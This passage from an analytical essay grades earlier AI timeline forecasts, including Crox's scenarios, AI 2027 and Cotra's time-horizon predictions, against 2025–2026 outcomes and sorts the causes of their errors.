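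The probabilities in the debate are closer than the 2040 median suggests. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Suppose an observer trusts the two equally and takes Kokotajlo's figure as 50%. Their trust in Erdil should rise to 62% (0.8 / 1.3) if no such AI exists by 2029, and their trust in Kokotajlo should rise to 71% if it does. Two more years without an intelligence explosion would therefore leave much of the disagreement unresolved, and the share of work that models can do by then may be better evidence about which of them is right.

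## How earlier updates of this kind have fared

Nobody can yet check a forecast of when AI will be able to do all cognitive work. But several such forecasts included intermediate predictions, and enough of these can now be checked to give some idea of where the method goes wrong.

### Crox's three scenarios

Crox's 2025 recalculation of Davidson's model includes three scenarios, which start from different guesses about the amount of AI research that companies could automate with the models of late 2024.

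| Scenario | Share in late 2024 | Prediction | Verdict in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10% | More than a third of AI research by the end of 2025, all cognitive tasks by the end of 2026 | Far too fast |
| Central | 2.5% | At least 10% of AI research by the end of 2025, at least 20% by the end of 2026 | About right for 2026 |
| Conservative | 1% | No significant speed-up of AI research before the early 2030s | Too slow, if METR is right about Anthropic |

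The central scenario's 20% is inside the range of 15% to 45% estimated above. Crox's 10% for the end of 2025 is harder to judge, because Crox meant what companies could automate with suitable tools, and the later figures measure other things. Claude led only 1% of Anthropic's research in March 2026, which would make 10% at least ten times too high. Kwa assumed 25% to 50% for January 2026, counting the time AI saved on tasks that people still did, and by that measure 10% was much too low.

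Getting 20% right is also weaker support for the method than it seems, because it tests only the starting share and the first part of the automation curve. It provides almost no evidence about Crox's figure of 2 × 10^32 for full automation.

Crox underestimated how much partial automation would increase the pace of research. In the central scenario, progress barely speeds up in 2026 and 2027 and accelerates sharply only in 2028, once AI does more than 80% of the work. METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, probably in large part because of AI, when AI was doing a far smaller share of the work.

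The revenue predictions did well. Crox expected the leading companies' revenue to grow three- to tenfold in 2025, and Lifland and colleagues report that Anthropic's has grown about tenfold a year for several years. The social predictions did worse. Crox expected most of society to become aware in 2026 of the prospect of full automation, and expected mass layoffs directly attributed to AI in some industries. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds no large effects on GDP or employment so far. Layoffs in a few industries could be too small to affect those totals, so this finding doesn't quite refute Crox's layoff prediction.

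The aggressive scenario's main prediction was wrong, but its predictions about mathematics were nearly right. In the scenario, models would solve almost all of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, by about the end of 2025. According to Todd, the best score was 40% then and 94% in September 2026, so the prediction was about nine months early. The scenario also had AI doing most of the research for some mathematics papers soon afterwards, which happened in 2026. Models can evidently reach the top of one field while still being unable to do most other work.

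### How AI 2027 scored

The AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent over the rest of that year. The project has since graded the scenario by pace, where 1 means a measure is on schedule and 0.5 means it is moving half as fast as predicted.

For example, in the scenario, the best score on the coding test SWE-bench Verified rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual score reached 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or about 0.2 times the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue, on the other hand, reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.

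In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this to roughly 75% in July and gave a range of 70% to 90% in August. Some of the increase may be because, by August, they had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench, where the result was poor. The method of averaging affects the estimate about as much. In February, averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while the 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the category figure because seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, which was mostly on schedule.

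How well a forecast matched a single measure could depend on which version of the forecast was used. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the group's 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had published, which contained an error.

Uplift did worst, and Second Thoughts grades it at 17%. The forecasters wrote the scenario before METR's first trial found that AI slowed developers down, and they later decided that their starting figure had been too high. The AI Futures Project told a reader that, by the revised estimate, uplift in late 2025 was about what the forecasters had originally assumed for early 2025, a delay of less than a year. Taking the 17% literally would mean multiplying the remaining time by six, which is a much larger correction than the error calls for.

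By November, the closely related measure of how much AI speeds up overall progress was ahead of the scenario. Lifland and colleagues calculated that a speed-up of 1.7x would be five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In February, they had projected a takeoff from late 2027 to mid-2029 using the previous year's average pace of 65%, which turned out to be a poor guide to the next year's pace.

### Two surprises in 2026

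In January 2026, Cotra forecast METR's longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, and Cotra added a little in case the recent, faster trend continued.

Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. That was half of the 24 hours forecast for the end of the year, but with ten months left, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged the forecast much too low and guessed that the year would end above 100 hours. Cotra didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, because its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. But Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least once, and AI agents had built things,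 such as a web browser, that would take a person weeks or months.

Cotra's March revision may have overcorrected. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that means 40 hours, it is at the 80th percentile of Cotra's original January forecast and less than half of the revised one. If the true horizon in February was eight hours, which is well inside METR's interval, doubling every 3.6 months would have brought it to 40 hours about eight months later. So the January forecast probably used too slow a trend, while the March revision may have started from too high a horizon. However, the work-week figure is rounded and second-hand, and companies have since released stronger models.

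Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) moved its forecast towards later dates because progress that year hadn't been unusually fast. That December, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. By April 2026, the group was moving its dates earlier again, and Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028.

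Kokotajlo's three ways of forecasting that milestone agreed in August, but another surprise followed. His settings gave less than a 4% chance to the 1.7x speed-up that the group inferred from METR's assessment in November. Agreement between the three methods didn't rule out a shared assumption about how slowly AI would start to help with research.

Lifland and colleagues have looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusions. The model may also have been more accurate than it now appears, since METR's estimate of the acceleration was lower when it included other developers' models.

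### Too slow on capability, too fast on consequences

The error in Cotra's 2020 forecast from biological comparisons was much larger. According to Astral Codex Ten's comparison, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, but it grew 10.7x a year, a difference of 2.8 orders of magnitude over six years. Most of that difference came from the underestimate of algorithmic progress described earlier. Cotra relied mainly on a study of image recognition in which the compute needed to match an older model halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year. She reduced this to about 30%, partly because researchers can't directly optimise for a transformative AI that doesn't exist yet.

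Cotra had said she spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the forecast. She also used a single growth rate instead of a range. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that the single rate made the forecast overconfident, and the forecast did give less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecasts.

Most other forecasters underestimated capabilities too. In August 2025, Todd predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, and models passed that within months. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to earn a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a mathematics problem as important as the Millennium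 Prize problems was about 2054, but AI solved one less than two years after the survey.

Forecasts that proved too fast came mostly from people who expected AI to transform the world soon. Todd found that company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and that events they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays, *Situational Awareness*, sketched AI revenue of about $100 billion a year. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* graded the essays in June 2026 and put revenue at about $60 billion by the most generous count. It left the prediction of human-level AI by 2027 open because models had not yet shown that they could complete a research project alone.

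Ordinary forecasters also sometimes overestimated the pace of progress. In the survey analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the best model scored 81%. However, they underestimated the AI companies' total revenue by about half. According to the August grading, the largest error in *AI 2027* was in how prominent AI would become in public opinion.

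### What caused the errors

Four mistakes account for most of these results.

| Mistake | Example | Size | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong compute growth | Cotra's 2020 forecast | 3.6x a year instead of 10.7x | Too slow |
| Wrong starting level | Uplift in *AI 2027* | Less than a year behind | Too fast |
| Wrong slope | Cotra's January 2026 forecast | Horizons doubling every five months instead of 3.6 | Too slow |
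| A measure that moved without the work | Time horizons in *AI 2027* | Over 100 times those on real work | Too fast |

Todd's errors were mainly of the third kind. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so many of his forecasts were halfway between that trend and the older one. *METR Time Horizons* similarly predicted early in 2026 that growth would slow that year or the next, but so far it hasn't. The August 2026 model's error was probably of this kind too, since it underestimated how steeply AI's contribution to research would rise.

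The last row poses the biggest problem for extrapolating from benchmarks. *AI 2027* was close to schedule on METR's tasks in February, but by Naam's comparison with internal work at OpenAI and Google, its predicted 80% horizons were 111 and 114 times too long. The scenario could therefore overestimate horizons on actual work by a factor of about 100 even while nearly matching the benchmark. Code output can mislead in the same way, since the eightfold rise at Anthropic probably reflects an uplift of only two or three times.

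### The least reliable step

The error in the growth rate of training compute moved dates the most, but forecasters can now measure training compute much better than in 2020, and an error in its growth rate partly cancels out when they calculate the date. A wrong starting level shifts the forecast by a roughly fixed amount, whereas an error in the slope, the amount of real work that each order of magnitude of compute automates, grows the further the forecast extrapolates. Lifland and Kokotajlo likewise attribute most of their uncertainty about dates to what a given amount of compute can achieve.

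Forecasters have gone wrong by predicting changes in the benchmark trend that didn't happen, or by treating it as a trend in actual work. Measuring the trend better wouldn't prevent these errors, since ErnestScribbler already found METR's doubling time to be robust.

The forecasts people still discuss are also a selected sample. Astral Codex Ten mentioned Crox's recalculation and remarked that its date of about 2030 matches current expectations. A similar calculation that gave 2060 might have gone unmentioned. No one has shown that Cotra's original date in the 2050s was wrong. It looks wrong only to people who now expect full automation much sooner. Forecasters gave many of the grades themselves, and some chose which predictions to count.

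The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded all 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025, and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Most of the predictions were about events in the next twelve months, which should be easier to predict than the compute needed for full automation.

Selection can also exaggerate errors, because people remember the most surprising misses. Kokotajlo's settings implied less than a 4% chance of what METR's report suggests, and Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a major open mathematics problem by the end of 2027. If both had used bell curves 50% wider, these chances would have been about 12% and 16%, and the outcomes would have been only mildly surprising. Cotra's January range needed no widening if the 40-hour figure is right.

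Widening the range for the slope by half therefore seems a reasonable minimum. Doing the same on a logarithmic scale to the automation gap, estimated above at five OOMs with a range of two to ten, gives a range of about 1.3 to 14 OOMs. With effective compute growing 12x a year, crossing the gap would take one to 13 years, instead of two to nine. The upper end should rise by at least this much, because every forecast scored here concerns work that models have already begun to do, and none covers the hardest tasks.
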